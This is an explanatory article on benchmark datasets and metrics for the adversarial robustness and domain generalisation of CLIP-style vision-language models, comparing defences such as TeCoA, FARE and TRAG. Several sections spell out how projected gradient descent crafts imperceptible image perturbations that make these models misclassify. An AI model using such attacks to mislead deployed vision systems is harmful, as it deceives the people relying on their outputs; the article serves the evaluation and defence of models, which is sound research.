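# Benchmark datasets for the adversarial robustness and domain generalisation of vision-language models

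## What a robustness score for a vision-language model measures

A vision-language model is a neural network that has been trained on images paired with text and can score how well an image and a sentence match. The best-known one is CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021. Developers use such models to label photographs, to find pictures from a written description, and to process images in chat systems. Robustness is the extent to which a model keeps giving correct answers when its inputs change. Researchers test it in two ways. In tests of adversarial robustness, an attacker alters each test image to make the model fail, usually by amounts too small to see. Tests of domain generalisation use images that come from a different source than the training images or are in a different style, such as sketches instead of photographs.

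Both kinds of test use benchmark datasets, which are fixed collections of images with labels or captions, so different groups can compare their results. A score such as 38% robust accuracy on pet photographs means little unless the reader knows how the model chooses a label, what the attacker could change, and how the testers calculated the score.

### How CLIP classifies without training on the task

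CLIP has two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into an embedding, a long list of numbers that can be treated as an arrow in a space with many dimensions, and both encoders use the same space. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained the encoders together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each training step used a batch of 32,768 pairs, and the training objective was to raise the cosine similarity of the true pairs and lower that of the mismatched pairings in the batch. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

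Nothing in this training fixes a list of classes. The user supplies the list afterwards, by writing one sentence (a prompt) for each class, in the simplest case "A photo of a {label}." with the class name filled in. The text encoder embeds the prompts, the image encoder embeds the image, and the class with the highest cosine similarity is the answer. This is zero-shot classification. A softmax turns the similarities into probabilities:

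$$p_c(x) = \frac{\exp(\cos(v, t_c)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(v, t_j)/\tau)}$$

Here $v$ is the embedding of image $x$, $t_c$ is the embedding of the prompt for class $c$, and $\tau$ is the temperature, which sets how strongly the softmax magnifies differences. Radford and colleagues learned $\tau$ during training but did not let it fall below 0.01, which is the usual value in later work. *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) multiplies each cosine by 100, which is equivalent to dividing by 0.01.

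A photograph of a cat might have cosine similarities of 0.25, 0.22 and 0.20 with the prompts for cat, fox and dog. Dividing by the temperature, 0.01, gives 25, 22 and 20. A softmax depends only on the differences between its inputs, so the three exponentials are in the ratio $1 : e^{-3} : e^{-5}$, and the probabilities are about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.01. The probability for cat is this high because the low temperature magnifies the small differences between the cosines.

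If the image embedding moves so that its cosine with the cat prompt falls to 0.23 and its cosine with the fox prompt rises to 0.24, the scaled values become 23, 24 and 20. The probabilities are then about 0.27, 0.72 and 0.01, and the answer is "fox". A small move can be enough to change the answer. Suppose that all embeddings have length 1 and that the cat and fox prompts have a cosine of 0.8 with each other. The vector from the cat prompt to the fox prompt then has length $\sqrt{2 - 1.6} \approx 0.63$. Shifting the image embedding in that direction by $0.03/0.63 \approx 0.05$, about a twentieth of its length, removes cat's original lead.

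The score also depends on how the prompts are worded, even without an attack. ImageNet, the standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, contains both construction cranes and the birds, and a text encoder given only the word "crane" cannot tell them apart. Radford and colleagues found that the "A photo of a" template raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points over bare class names, and that averaging the text embeddings of 80 different prompts added another 3.5. Two papers can therefore report different baseline accuracies for the same CLIP weights on the same images.

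### Separate encoders, fused encoders and chat models

CLIP encodes the image and the text separately and compares them only at the end, by cosine similarity. *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (Zhang, Yi and Sang, 2022) calls such models aligned and contrasts them with fused models, which add a third network that processes both inputs together. Its main example of a fused model is ALBEF, introduced in *Align before Fuse* (Li, Selvaraju and colleagues, 2021). ALBEF has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained much as CLIP's are to give matching images and texts similar representations, followed by a multimodal encoder whose layers let the words attend to parts of the image. The multimodal encoder outputs a matching score, the probability that the image and text belong together. TCL, introduced in *Vision-Language Pre-Training with Triple Contrastive Learning*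 (2022), has the same three-part layout.

CLIP and ALBEF differ in how they perform retrieval, the task of finding the right caption for an image or the right image for a caption. CLIP ranks all candidates by cosine similarity. ALBEF shortlists candidates by the similarity of its separate embeddings, then reorders the shortlist by matching score, which is slower per pair but captures finer detail. Fused models also handle tasks that plain CLIP does not, such as visual entailment (deciding whether a sentence follows from an image, contradicts it or does neither) and visual grounding (finding the region of an image that a phrase describes). An attacker can target a fused model's joint embedding as well as its separate ones.

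Large chat models that accept images are a third type. Developers build many of them by connecting a vision encoder already aligned with language, often CLIP's, to a large language model and training the combination on instructions that involve images (Li, Li and colleagues, *Generalizing Vision-Language Models to Novel Domains*, 2025). These models output free text, so there is no fixed list of cosines to compare. But the image still passes through the encoder, which is one reason results on CLIP matter to people who never use CLIP directly.

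### What the attacker may do

A statement of what an attacker can change, by how much, and with what knowledge is a threat model. Most benchmarks in this field use one threat model for images. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to image $x$, whose correct label is $y$, and chooses it to make the model's loss $L$ as large as possible within a limit:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x + \delta, y)$$

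The loss is normally the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class. In the cat example, it rises from about 0.05 to 1.3 when the embedding moves. The norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value in the image, and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget.

An ordinary digital image stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue, and software rescales them to run from 0 to 1. A budget of 1/255 is therefore one step on the original scale. A pixel with values (120, 64, 200) may become (121, 63, 201), and no viewer would notice. These small changes can have a large combined effect because the attacker may shift every value, and an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the size at which CLIP is commonly tested, has 150,528 of them. To a first approximation, shifting each value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases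 the loss raises the loss by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of its slopes, one for each pixel value.

A threat model also specifies what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute the gradients of its loss exactly. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the weights, but can still attempt a transfer attack by computing the perturbation on another model and applying it to the target. Attacks lose much of their strength when transferred this way. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Set-level Guidance Attack*, applied perturbations computed on ALBEF to TCL and saw success rates fall sharply, even though the two models share an architecture. A low success rate under transfer is therefore weak evidence that the target model is robust.

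If a task includes text, the attacker may edit that too, but pixel budgets don't apply to text. Zhang and colleagues let the attacker replace at most one token (a word or piece of a word) in a caption and alter the image within a budget of 2/255.

### Projected gradient descent, step by step

No formula gives the best perturbation for a deep network, so attackers search for it. The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) set out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*.

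1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Run the model on the current image and compute the loss for the correct label.
3. Compute the gradient, which gives for each pixel value the direction of change that raises the loss.
4. Move every value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in that direction, ignoring how steep the slope is.
5. Pull back any value that has left the budget, or the valid range from 0 to 1, to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
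6. Repeat from step 2 a set number of times, then hand the result to the model.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(x^k, y))\big)$$

*ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) uses typical settings: a budget of 4/255, ten steps of 1/255 each, and a random start. A pixel value of 120 can then end anywhere from 116 to 124. If the random start puts it at 118 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, it reaches 124 after six steps, and the projection holds it there for the remaining four. The same procedure works without class labels. For retrieval, Zhang and colleagues replace the classification loss with a measure of how far the attacked embedding has moved from the original.

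PGD can find a point that is bad for the model without finding the worst one. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they granted that isolated worse points could exist. They tested small images, MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 objects, on networks with no extra defence. PGD can prove that a defended CLIP has a weakness, but if it fails, a better search might still succeed. Stricter evaluations therefore add AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of attacks, or adaptive attacks aimed at the whole defended system.

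### How the testers count

Let $f(x)$ be the label that the model gives to image $x$, and let the test set have $n$ images with correct labels $y_i$. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the same share after an attack has added a perturbation $\delta_i$ to each image:

$$\text{clean} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i] \qquad \text{robust} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[f(x_i + \delta_i) = y_i]$$

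The bold 1 equals one for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026) reports that, on the Oxford Pets dataset, an undefended CLIP has 87.4% clean accuracy and 1.0% robust accuracy under ten steps of PGD at 1/255.

Attack success rate looks at the same events from the attacker's side:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{number of results correct before the attack and wrong after it}}{\text{number of results correct before the attack}}$$

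Papers differ on the denominator of the attack success rate. For the pets figures above, dividing by only the images CLIP classified correctly before the attack gives about 98.9%. Dividing by all the test images would give 86.4%, because the 12.6% that CLIP already got wrong would count as failed attacks. The gap is wider on harder datasets, where the model misclassifies many images even without an attack.

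Retrieval needs its own measure, since there are no classes. For a set of queries $Q$, Recall@K is

$$\text{R@}K = \frac{\text{number of queries with a labelled match among the top } K \text{ results}}{|Q|}$$

and Recall@1 counts only the top-ranked result. The two directions are not equally hard. Li and colleagues report that their larger ALBEF model, after fine-tuning on the captioned photographs of Flickr30K, reaches a Recall@1 of 95.9% from image to text and 85.6% from text to image. Each image in that dataset has several captions, any of which counts as a hit, whereas each caption has a single labelled image. Attack success in retrieval is then the share of queries that lose their match from the top $K$, so a paper has to state both $K$ and the direction.

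### A changed world and a worst case

Distribution shift means that test images differ systematically from training images. The 2025 survey by Li and colleagues writes this as $P(X_S) \neq P(X_T)$, where $P(X_S)$ is the distribution of training images and $P(X_T)$ that of test images. Domain generalisation is the strict case in which the model gets no data from the target domain during training, not even unlabelled images. This condition is hard to verify for CLIP, because its 400 million web training images may well include sketches, cartoons and satellite photographs. Radford and colleagues nonetheless regard zero-shot tests on datasets such as CIFAR-10 mainly as tests of distribution shift and domain generalisation, because naming everyday objects is not really a new task for the model.

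Set side by side, the two notions of robustness are different quantities:

$$\text{under shift: } \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim T}\,\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y] \qquad \text{under attack: } \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim S}\,\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathbf{1}[f(x+\delta)=y]$$

A shift test measures a model's average accuracy on images from a different distribution $T$. An attack test keeps the original images $S$ and checks, for each one, whether any point in a tiny region around it makes the model fail. Success on one test implies little about the other, because a pencil sketch of a cat lies far outside the 1/255 region around any photograph of a cat, and the perturbations that PGD finds would practically never appear in a random sample of pictures. For example, Radford and colleagues found zero-shot CLIP much more robust to natural shifts than ImageNet-trained models of equal accuracy, an advantage that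 later work measures as effective robustness. Yet an attack at 1/255 reduces the accuracy of CLIP models to almost zero on many datasets.

The two measurements also have different kinds of error. Accuracy under shift is a sample average, so with 10,000 independently drawn images and an accuracy of 60%, the sampling error is about one percentage point either way. Measured accuracy under attack is biased upwards when the search misses perturbations that would make the model fail, and testing more images does not reduce that bias.

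### What people do to raise the scores

Adversarial training, as formulated by Mądry and colleagues, alternates between attacking the current model and updating its weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. Adversarial fine-tuning does this to a pretrained model. Applied naively to CLIP, it destroys the model's zero-shot ability. *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025) explains that it breaks the alignment between images and text on which that ability depends. In *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022) proposed the first remedy, TeCoA, which trains the image encoder to keep each attacked image close to the text of its correct class. They reported an average robustness gain of over 31 points across ImageNet and 15 other datasets.

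FARE, from *Robust CLIP* (2024), uses no labels and moves the embedding of each attacked image towards the original CLIP's embedding of the clean image. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes PMG-AFT as combining training on attacked images with a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions. All of these defences trade clean accuracy for robust accuracy, at different rates. In Fu and Zhang's comparison on Oxford Pets, TeCoA has 62.1% clean and 38.4% robust accuracy, and FARE has 79.4% and 31.1%, so their ranking depends on which accuracy is compared.

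Prompt learning keeps the encoders frozen and replaces the words of the prompt template with learned vectors. *CoDoL* (2025) motivates this by noting that good templates take expertise and a lot of time to write by hand. Most prompt learning aims to improve accuracy on new classes or domains, but training the prompts on adversarial images makes it a defence against attacks. Test-time adaptation adjusts prompts or other parameters using unlabelled test inputs as they arrive, for example to make the model's predictions more confident.

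A test-time defence leaves the model's weights unchanged and processes each input, prompt or embedding at inference. ATAC, for instance, flips and rotates the image, measures how the embedding shifts, and corrects the embedding if the shifts are in similar directions. Test-time defences avoid retraining but slow every prediction. Su and Balogh found that 1,000 images took 3.6 seconds with undefended CLIP, 18.4 with ATAC, and 916 with R-TPT, which tunes the prompt for each image.

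Scores reported for test-time defences can also differ greatly from robust accuracy as defined. Su and Balogh report that ATAC achieves 91.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 79.4% clean accuracy. Worst-case accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker can always leave the image unchanged. Su and Balogh themselves found that ATAC exploits a flaw in untargeted gradient attacks, which count any wrong answer as a success, so the 91.8% measures resistance to that particular attack rather than worst-case accuracy.

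## Image classification datasets under pixel attacks

Many of the robustness scores in this field come from one collection of image classification datasets. *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, the 2022 paper that introduced TeCoA, tested CLIP on ImageNet and 15 other datasets, and later papers reused this collection with small changes. *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2024) used ImageNet, Tiny-ImageNet (a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes) and 14 other datasets. The last column below gives the clean accuracy that Yu and colleagues measured for undefended CLIP ViT-B/32, whose image encoder splits each picture into patches of 32 by 32 pixels.

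| Group | Dataset | Classes | Image size (pixels) | CLIP clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General objects | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32 × 32 | 88.1 |
| | CIFAR-100 | 100 | 32 × 32 | 60.5 |
| | STL-10 | 10 | 96 × 96 | 97.0 |
| | Caltech-101 | 101 | varies, about 300 × 200 | 85.3 |
| | Caltech-256 | 256 | varies | 81.7 |
| Fine-grained | Oxford Pets | 37 | varies | 87.4 |
| | Stanford Cars | 196 | varies | 52.0 |
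| | Flowers102 | 102 | varies | 65.5 |
| | Food101 | 101 | up to 512 × 512 | 83.9 |
| | FGVC Aircraft | 100 | varies | 20.3 |
| Scenes | SUN397 | 397 | varies | 57.3 |
| Textures | DTD | 47 | varies | 40.7 |
| Satellite | EuroSAT | 10 | 64 × 64 | 42.6 |
| Medical | PCAM | 2 | 96 × 96 | 52.1 |
| Fine-tuning sources | ImageNet | 1,000 | varies | 59.2 |
| | Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 64 × 64 | 57.3 |

The general-object datasets are the closest to ImageNet, and STL-10 takes its images from it. CIFAR-10 and STL-10 share nine of their ten classes, but STL-10 images have nine times as many pixels, so comparing the two gives a rough idea of how much low resolution reduces robust accuracy. With TeCoA, Yu and colleagues measured 67.2% robust accuracy on STL-10 and 30.3% on CIFAR-10.

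In the fine-grained datasets, the classes differ only in details, such as the breed of a dog or the variant of an airliner. The prompts for these classes have similar embeddings, so a small shift in the image embedding can change the prediction. SUN397 contains images of places, where no single object determines the label. DTD's labels describe textures, such as "striped" or "bubbly". EuroSAT contains satellite images labelled by land use, and PCAM contains images of lymph-node tissue labelled by whether they contain tumour. These images look very different from the photographs in ImageNet, so they test whether robustness carries over to a new kind of image.

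### How a test runs

The usual procedure has five steps.

1. Fine-tune CLIP's image encoder on attacked images from ImageNet or Tiny-ImageNet, and leave the text encoder as it was.
2. For each test set, write a prompt for every class name and compute its embedding.
3. Attack each test image within the budget, using the fine-tuned model's own gradients.
4. Record clean and robust accuracy for the dataset.
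5. Take the plain average over all the datasets.

Step 5 weights every dataset equally, whether it has two classes or a thousand. The score is "zero-shot" for datasets that played no part in step 1. Papers often include the fine-tuning dataset in the average anyway, as Yu and colleagues do with Tiny-ImageNet, though they note that it is not a strict zero-shot test.

Yu and colleagues made their training images with two steps of PGD at a budget of 1/255 and their test images with 100 steps at the same budget. Training took only three to four hours on an RTX 3090, a gaming graphics card, because the fine-tuning set is small. Tiny-ImageNet has 100,000 images (*Quality Text, Robust Vision*, 2025), while ImageNet has about 1.3 million.

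*Robust CLIP*, the paper that introduced FARE, trained on full ImageNet for two epochs (passes through the data) with ten steps of PGD. It tested with the first two attacks in AutoAttack, at 100 iterations each. On PCAM, it ran only one of them because the other's loss function needs more than two classes. It attacked 1,000 images per dataset but measured clean accuracy on every image.

### What the fine-tuning methods optimise

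TeCoA uses the class labels of the fine-tuning set. With $\theta$ for the image encoder's weights and $p_y$ for the zero-shot probability of the correct class, its objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; -\log p_y(x+\delta)$$

The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. The probability runs over the class names of the fine-tuning set only. *Robust CLIP* objects that TeCoA therefore takes no account of how an embedding moves relative to any other text, and gives this as the reason for its loss of clean accuracy on other datasets. FARE has neither labels nor text in its objective. It compares the new encoder $f_\theta$ with a frozen copy of the original, $f_0$:

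$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \|f_\theta(x+\delta) - f_0(x)\|_2^2$$

The paper proves that closeness in this sense limits the effect on every possible prompt, because moving the embedding by a distance $d$ changes its cosine with any text by at most $2d/\|f_0(x)\|$. A move of 0.5% of the embedding's length can change a cosine by at most 0.01. In the earlier cat example, where cat led fox by 0.03, the answer would stay "cat" even if cat's cosine fell by 0.01 and fox's rose by 0.01.

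In October 2026, *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* compared this kind of matching with the kind in PMG-AFT, which keeps the class probabilities near those of the original model. Let $\Delta r$ be the drift, meaning the fine-tuned model's embedding of the attacked image minus the original model's embedding of the clean one, both scaled to length 1. For a text with embedding $s$, the cosine changes by exactly $s \cdot \Delta r$. FARE's approach penalises drift equally in all directions, including many that matter to no text. For small drifts, matching probabilities amounts to the penalty

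$$\frac{1}{4\tau^2}\sum_{i,j} p_i\, p_j\, \big((s_i - s_j)\cdot \Delta r\big)^2$$

Each pair of classes has a weight $p_i p_j$. In the cat example, the cat-fox pair has about 150 times the weight of the fox-dog pair, because the original model gives cat 150 times the probability of dog. Drift that confuses foxes with dogs therefore adds almost nothing to the sum for that image, and the sum has no term for texts outside the candidate list. The paper's method, TRAG, measures how the text encoder's output shifts when the word embeddings in a prompt change slightly, and penalises drift most in the directions of the largest shifts. It weights the prompts by their relevance to each image.

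TGA-ZSR, from Yu and colleagues, uses attention maps to defend against attacks. Multiplying the features of each part of an image by the embedding of the correct class gives a map of where the image matches the text. Under attack, this map shifted to the background or another object, or vanished. The method adds two terms to the classification loss. One pulls the map of the attacked image towards the original model's map of the clean image, and the other pulls the fine-tuned model's map of the clean image towards the same target. In an ablation, the classification loss alone gave 45.0% clean and 29.5% robust accuracy. Adding the attacked-image term raised these to 50.0% and 31.7%, and then adding the clean-image term raised them to 56.5% and 42.0%. Surprisingly, most of the gain in robustness came from the clean-image term, which uses no attacked images.

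Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* that an attack often makes CLIP both wrong and more confident. Their method, UCAT, makes the attacked image's similarities match the clean image's in overall size as well as in proportion. Softmax probabilities don't depend on overall size, so lowering every cosine by 0.1 leaves them unchanged. UCAT converts each cosine $c_k$ into an amount of evidence, $\exp((c_k+1)/0.07)$, so the same change cuts the total evidence to about a quarter of its original value.

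### Scores up to 2026

The TRAG paper has the most recent comparison of models fine-tuned on ImageNet. It tests seven methods, each at the perturbation budget used in its training, and averages the results over 16 datasets. On these datasets, undefended CLIP has 65.6% clean accuracy and 0.35% robust accuracy at 2/255. QT-AFT, from *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, adds detailed image captions to FARE-style matching. *AGFT* (2026) replaces the hard class labels with the original model's softened predictions.

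| Method | 1/255: clean / robust | 2/255: clean / robust | 4/255: clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 56.3 / 38.4 | 49.2 / 26.3 | 37.5 / 14.0 |
| PMG-AFT | 59.6 / 42.7 | 54.1 / 32.0 | 42.0 / 17.6 |
| FARE | 61.9 / 38.7 | 57.1 / 29.3 | 47.7 / 17.9 |
| TGA-ZSR | 58.4 / 37.7 | 52.6 / 29.3 | 43.9 / 18.7 |
| QT-AFT | 61.0 / 39.6 | 56.1 / 29.9 | 48.0 / 18.7 |
| AGFT | 60.9 / 43.2 | 56.4 / 33.6 | 49.0 / 21.4 |
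| TRAG | 63.7 / 44.4 | 59.6 / 35.1 | 54.6 / 22.2 |

Over four years, newer methods have raised robust accuracy six to nine points above TeCoA's, depending on the perturbation budget. At 4/255, the best method still classifies fewer than a quarter of attacked images correctly. Clean accuracy has improved more, by 17 points at 4/255.

The methods' ranking depends on the attack budget. TGA-ZSR has the lowest robust accuracy of the seven at 1/255 but the third highest at 4/255, while PMG-AFT drops from third to sixth. These averages include ImageNet, which every method was trained on. At 2/255, TRAG leads AGFT by 1.5 points overall, but its lead is 8.7 points on ImageNet and averages 1.0 point on the other datasets.

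Two sets of scores for models fine-tuned on Tiny-ImageNet come from experiments with nearly the same design. Both experiments use ViT-B/32 and the same 16 datasets, with two-step attacks at 1/255 in training and 100-step PGD attacks in testing.

| Method | Yu and colleagues: clean / robust | Lu and colleagues: clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 45.8 / 28.1 | 43.8 / 29.9 |
| FARE | 59.9 / 18.3 | 53.0 / 12.8 |
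| PMG-AFT | 46.6 / 32.5 | 53.7 / 31.6 |
| TGA-ZSR | 56.4 / 42.1 | 49.9 / 31.6 |
| UCAT | – | 54.2 / 32.2 |

TGA-ZSR's robust accuracy is more than ten points lower in the 2026 test than in the original test. Random variation between training runs is unlikely to explain the drop, because Yu and colleagues report a standard deviation of only 0.12 points for their average. One known difference is the batch size, which was 128 in the original test and 256 in the later one. The drop is far larger than the 0.6-point gap between UCAT and PMG-AFT.

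Yu and colleagues also ran AutoAttack at 1/255, where TGA-ZSR led PMG-AFT by 0.1 points (30.9% against 30.8%), down from 9.6. They changed the weight of one loss term for that experiment, so the two leads come from different TGA-ZSR models. They acknowledge that the improvement under AutoAttack is limited.

How FARE compares with TeCoA depends on the fine-tuning dataset. With Tiny-ImageNet, FARE has much lower robust accuracy than TeCoA: 18% against 28% in Yu and colleagues, 13% against 30% in Lu and colleagues, and 4% against 9% in Su and Balogh, who used a budget of 4/255. With ImageNet, the TRAG paper reports that FARE matches TeCoA at a budget of 1/255 and beats it at larger ones.

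### One defence under seven protocols

TeCoA is the usual baseline, so its scores show how much the settings alone can do.

| Source | Fine-tuning set | Budget | Image encoder | Datasets in the average | Clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* | ImageNet | 1/255 | ViT-B/32 | 16 | 56.3 / 38.4 |
| *Robust CLIP*, original TeCoA weights | ImageNet | 1/255 | ViT-B/32 | 13 | 50.3 / 38.2 |
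| *Robust CLIP*, retrained | ImageNet | 1/255 | ViT-B/32 | 13 | 53.1 / 38.2 |
| *Robust CLIP*, retrained | ImageNet | 4/255 | ViT-L/14 | 13 | 54.2 / 31.9 |
| Yu and colleagues | Tiny-ImageNet | 1/255 | ViT-B/32 | 16 | 45.8 / 28.1 |
| Lu and colleagues | Tiny-ImageNet | 1/255 | ViT-B/32 | 16 | 43.8 / 29.9 |
| Su and Balogh | Tiny-ImageNet | 4/255 | ViT-B/32 | 13 | 35.6 / 8.5 |

TeCoA's robust accuracy is 38.4% in the top row but 8.5% in the bottom row. Most of that gap probably comes from the difference in perturbation budget. In the TRAG paper, with the training and test sets held fixed, raising the budget from 1/255 to 4/255 lowers TeCoA's clean accuracy from 56.3% to 37.5% and its robust accuracy from 38.4% to 14.0%.

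The choice of datasets accounts for some of the remaining difference. Su and Balogh leave out ImageNet, SUN397 and PCAM, and include Country211, where the task is to name the country where a photograph was taken. TeCoA classifies 3.7% of those images correctly before the attack and 0.2% after it. Without Country211, the averages in the bottom row would be 38.3% clean and 9.2% robust. The clean average would then be about the same as for the ImageNet-trained model at 4/255, and the robust average about five points lower. That five-point gap combines the effects of Tiny-ImageNet, the training recipe, the attack and the remaining differences between the suites, which can't be separated using the published scores.

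Two papers that each use 16 datasets may not use the same 16. The TRAG paper omits PCAM and Tiny-ImageNet and adds ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which show ImageNet classes in other styles. *Robust CLIP* also includes ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, but it keeps PCAM and omits Food101, SUN397 and Caltech-256.

Robust accuracy also depends heavily on model size. At 4/255, TeCoA averages 31.9% robust accuracy with ViT-L/14, the larger encoder used in chat models such as LLaVA, and 14.0% with ViT-B/32 in the TRAG paper. Only the ViT-L/14 average includes PCAM, and it would still be 30.9% without it.

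The 1/255 budget drew criticism early on. *Language-Driven Anchors for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2023) remarked that the evidence for TeCoA was limited to "extremely tiny adversarial noise". *Robust CLIP* describes 4/255 as the standard for ImageNet. A model that scores well at 1/255 may do poorly at 4/255. FARE trained at 1/255 has 38.0% zero-shot robust accuracy at that budget and 2.9% at 4/255.

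### Retraining the baseline

The original TeCoA model was trained for ten epochs with two PGD steps per image. *Robust CLIP* trained its own version for two epochs with ten steps and a different optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates), using about the same amount of compute. This raised robust accuracy on ImageNet at 1/255 from 35.8% to 53.2%, and clean accuracy from 54.6% to 70.3%. A new method compared with the original weights on ImageNet could therefore have shown a gain of about 17 points in robust accuracy from its training settings alone.

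On the other 13 datasets, the average robust accuracy stayed at 38.2%. At 2/255 it fell slightly, from 27.1% to 26.6%. The new settings made TeCoA much better on its own training task but did not improve its zero-shot robustness. In an average over all 14 datasets, the ImageNet gain alone would have added 1.2 points, as much as TRAG's lead over AGFT at 1/255.

Later papers configure the baselines differently. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* adopted the revised settings for TeCoA. *AGFT* kept TeCoA's official settings but retuned the learning rate of PMG-AFT, because PMG-AFT was developed on a smaller dataset than ImageNet and its defaults might not suit the larger one. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* raises a similar concern about TGA-ZSR, whose original setup performs worse on ImageNet. Retuning is fairer to older methods than copying their defaults, but it also means that two papers can report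 different scores for the same method without either being wrong.

### What the average contains

PCAM has two classes of about equal size, so a model that answers "tumour" for every image has about 50% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy is the same, because no perturbation can change its answer. Yu and colleagues report 49.91% clean and 48.88% robust accuracy on PCAM for FT-Adv, a model produced by plain adversarial fine-tuning with CLIP's original training loss. PCAM therefore contributes $48.88/16 \approx 3.06$ points to FT-Adv's average robust accuracy of 28.83% over 16 datasets.

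Removing a dataset with score $r$ from an average $A$ over $N$ datasets lowers the average by $(r-A)/(N-1)$. Removing PCAM lowers the FT-Adv. average by 1.34 points to 27.49, a modest change but often larger than the differences between methods. In *Robust CLIP*, FARE leads TeCoA by 0.5 points at 4/255 (32.4% against 31.9%, both trained at that budget with ViT-L/14). On PCAM, FARE has 50.0% clean accuracy and 50.2% robust accuracy at both 2/255 and 4/255, which is what a constant answer would produce, while TeCoA has 44.0% at 4/255. Without PCAM, the averages are 31.0% for FARE and 30.9% for TeCoA. Even with PCAM, the lead is too small to mean much, because with 1,000 images per dataset the sampling error of such an average is about 0.7 points either way.

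Including PCAM can also hide a method's lead. In the test by Lu and colleagues, PMG-AFT has 55.5% robust accuracy on PCAM and UCAT has 30.4%, which cuts UCAT's average lead over PMG-AFT from 2.3 points to 0.6. The paper attributes UCAT's weakness on PCAM and EuroSAT to their distance from natural photographs. CLIP's similarities are unreliable on these datasets even without an attack, so UCAT has less to preserve. That is plausible, since undefended CLIP has only 52% clean accuracy on PCAM, where guessing would give 50%. But this also makes PCAM a poor test of any of the defences, because CLIP has almost no accuracy above chance for an attack to remove.

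If the classes in each dataset were equally common, a model that gave the same answer for every image would average about 5.7% robust accuracy over the 16 datasets, and more than half of that would come from PCAM. Yu and colleagues report 4.9% for undefended CLIP. On EuroSAT, which has ten classes, a constant answer gets about 10%, while TeCoA, PMG-AFT and TGA-ZSR get between 12% and 14%.

Including the fine-tuning dataset in the average can change how methods rank. In Yu and colleagues' results, FT-Adv. has a higher average than TeCoA, 28.8% to 28.1%, but this includes a 14-point lead on Tiny-ImageNet, the dataset both were trained on. Over the other 15 datasets, TeCoA is ahead, 27.4% to 27.3%.

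Datasets that are easy for CLIP also dominate the average. STL-10, Caltech-101, Caltech-256 and PCAM together supply 47% of TeCoA's total in that table, while FGVC Aircraft supplies less than half a percent. Undefended CLIP recognises only about 20% of the aircraft, and TeCoA recognises 6.8%. An attack at 1/255 reduces TeCoA to 1.6%, close to the 1% or so that naming the same variant every time would get. TGA-ZSR reaches 4.8% under attack, almost three times TeCoA's score, but this adds only 0.2 points to its average. Its improvement on STL-10, from 67% to 84%, adds more than a full point. A method could therefore make large relative progress on hard fine-grained classes without visibly changing its average.

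### Small images at 224 pixels

CLIP's encoders take images of 224 by 224 pixels, so software has to enlarge a CIFAR image sevenfold in each direction. An attacker may perturb the image before or after this step. The original has 3,072 colour values to perturb, while the enlarged image has 150,528, which is 49 times as many.

Suppose the software enlarges an image by copying each pixel into a block of 49. An attacker of the small image must change all 49 copies by the same amount, while an attacker of the enlarged image can change each one separately. Any perturbation of the small image can also be made on the enlarged one, so worst-case robust accuracy is at least as high when the attack comes before the enlargement. To a first approximation, attacking the enlarged image raises the loss by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute slopes of the loss with respect to each pixel. When the attack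 is on the small image, slopes of opposite sign within a block partly cancel. If the slopes were independent, this attack would be about a seventh as strong. Neighbouring slopes are not independent, and real software enlarges more smoothly, so the true factor will differ.

*Robust CLIP* attacks CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10 at their original sizes and all other datasets at 224 by 224. Su and Balogh put every dataset through CLIP's standard preprocessing. So a budget of 4/255 on CIFAR-10 may not be the same threat in two papers.

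### What papers report besides the average

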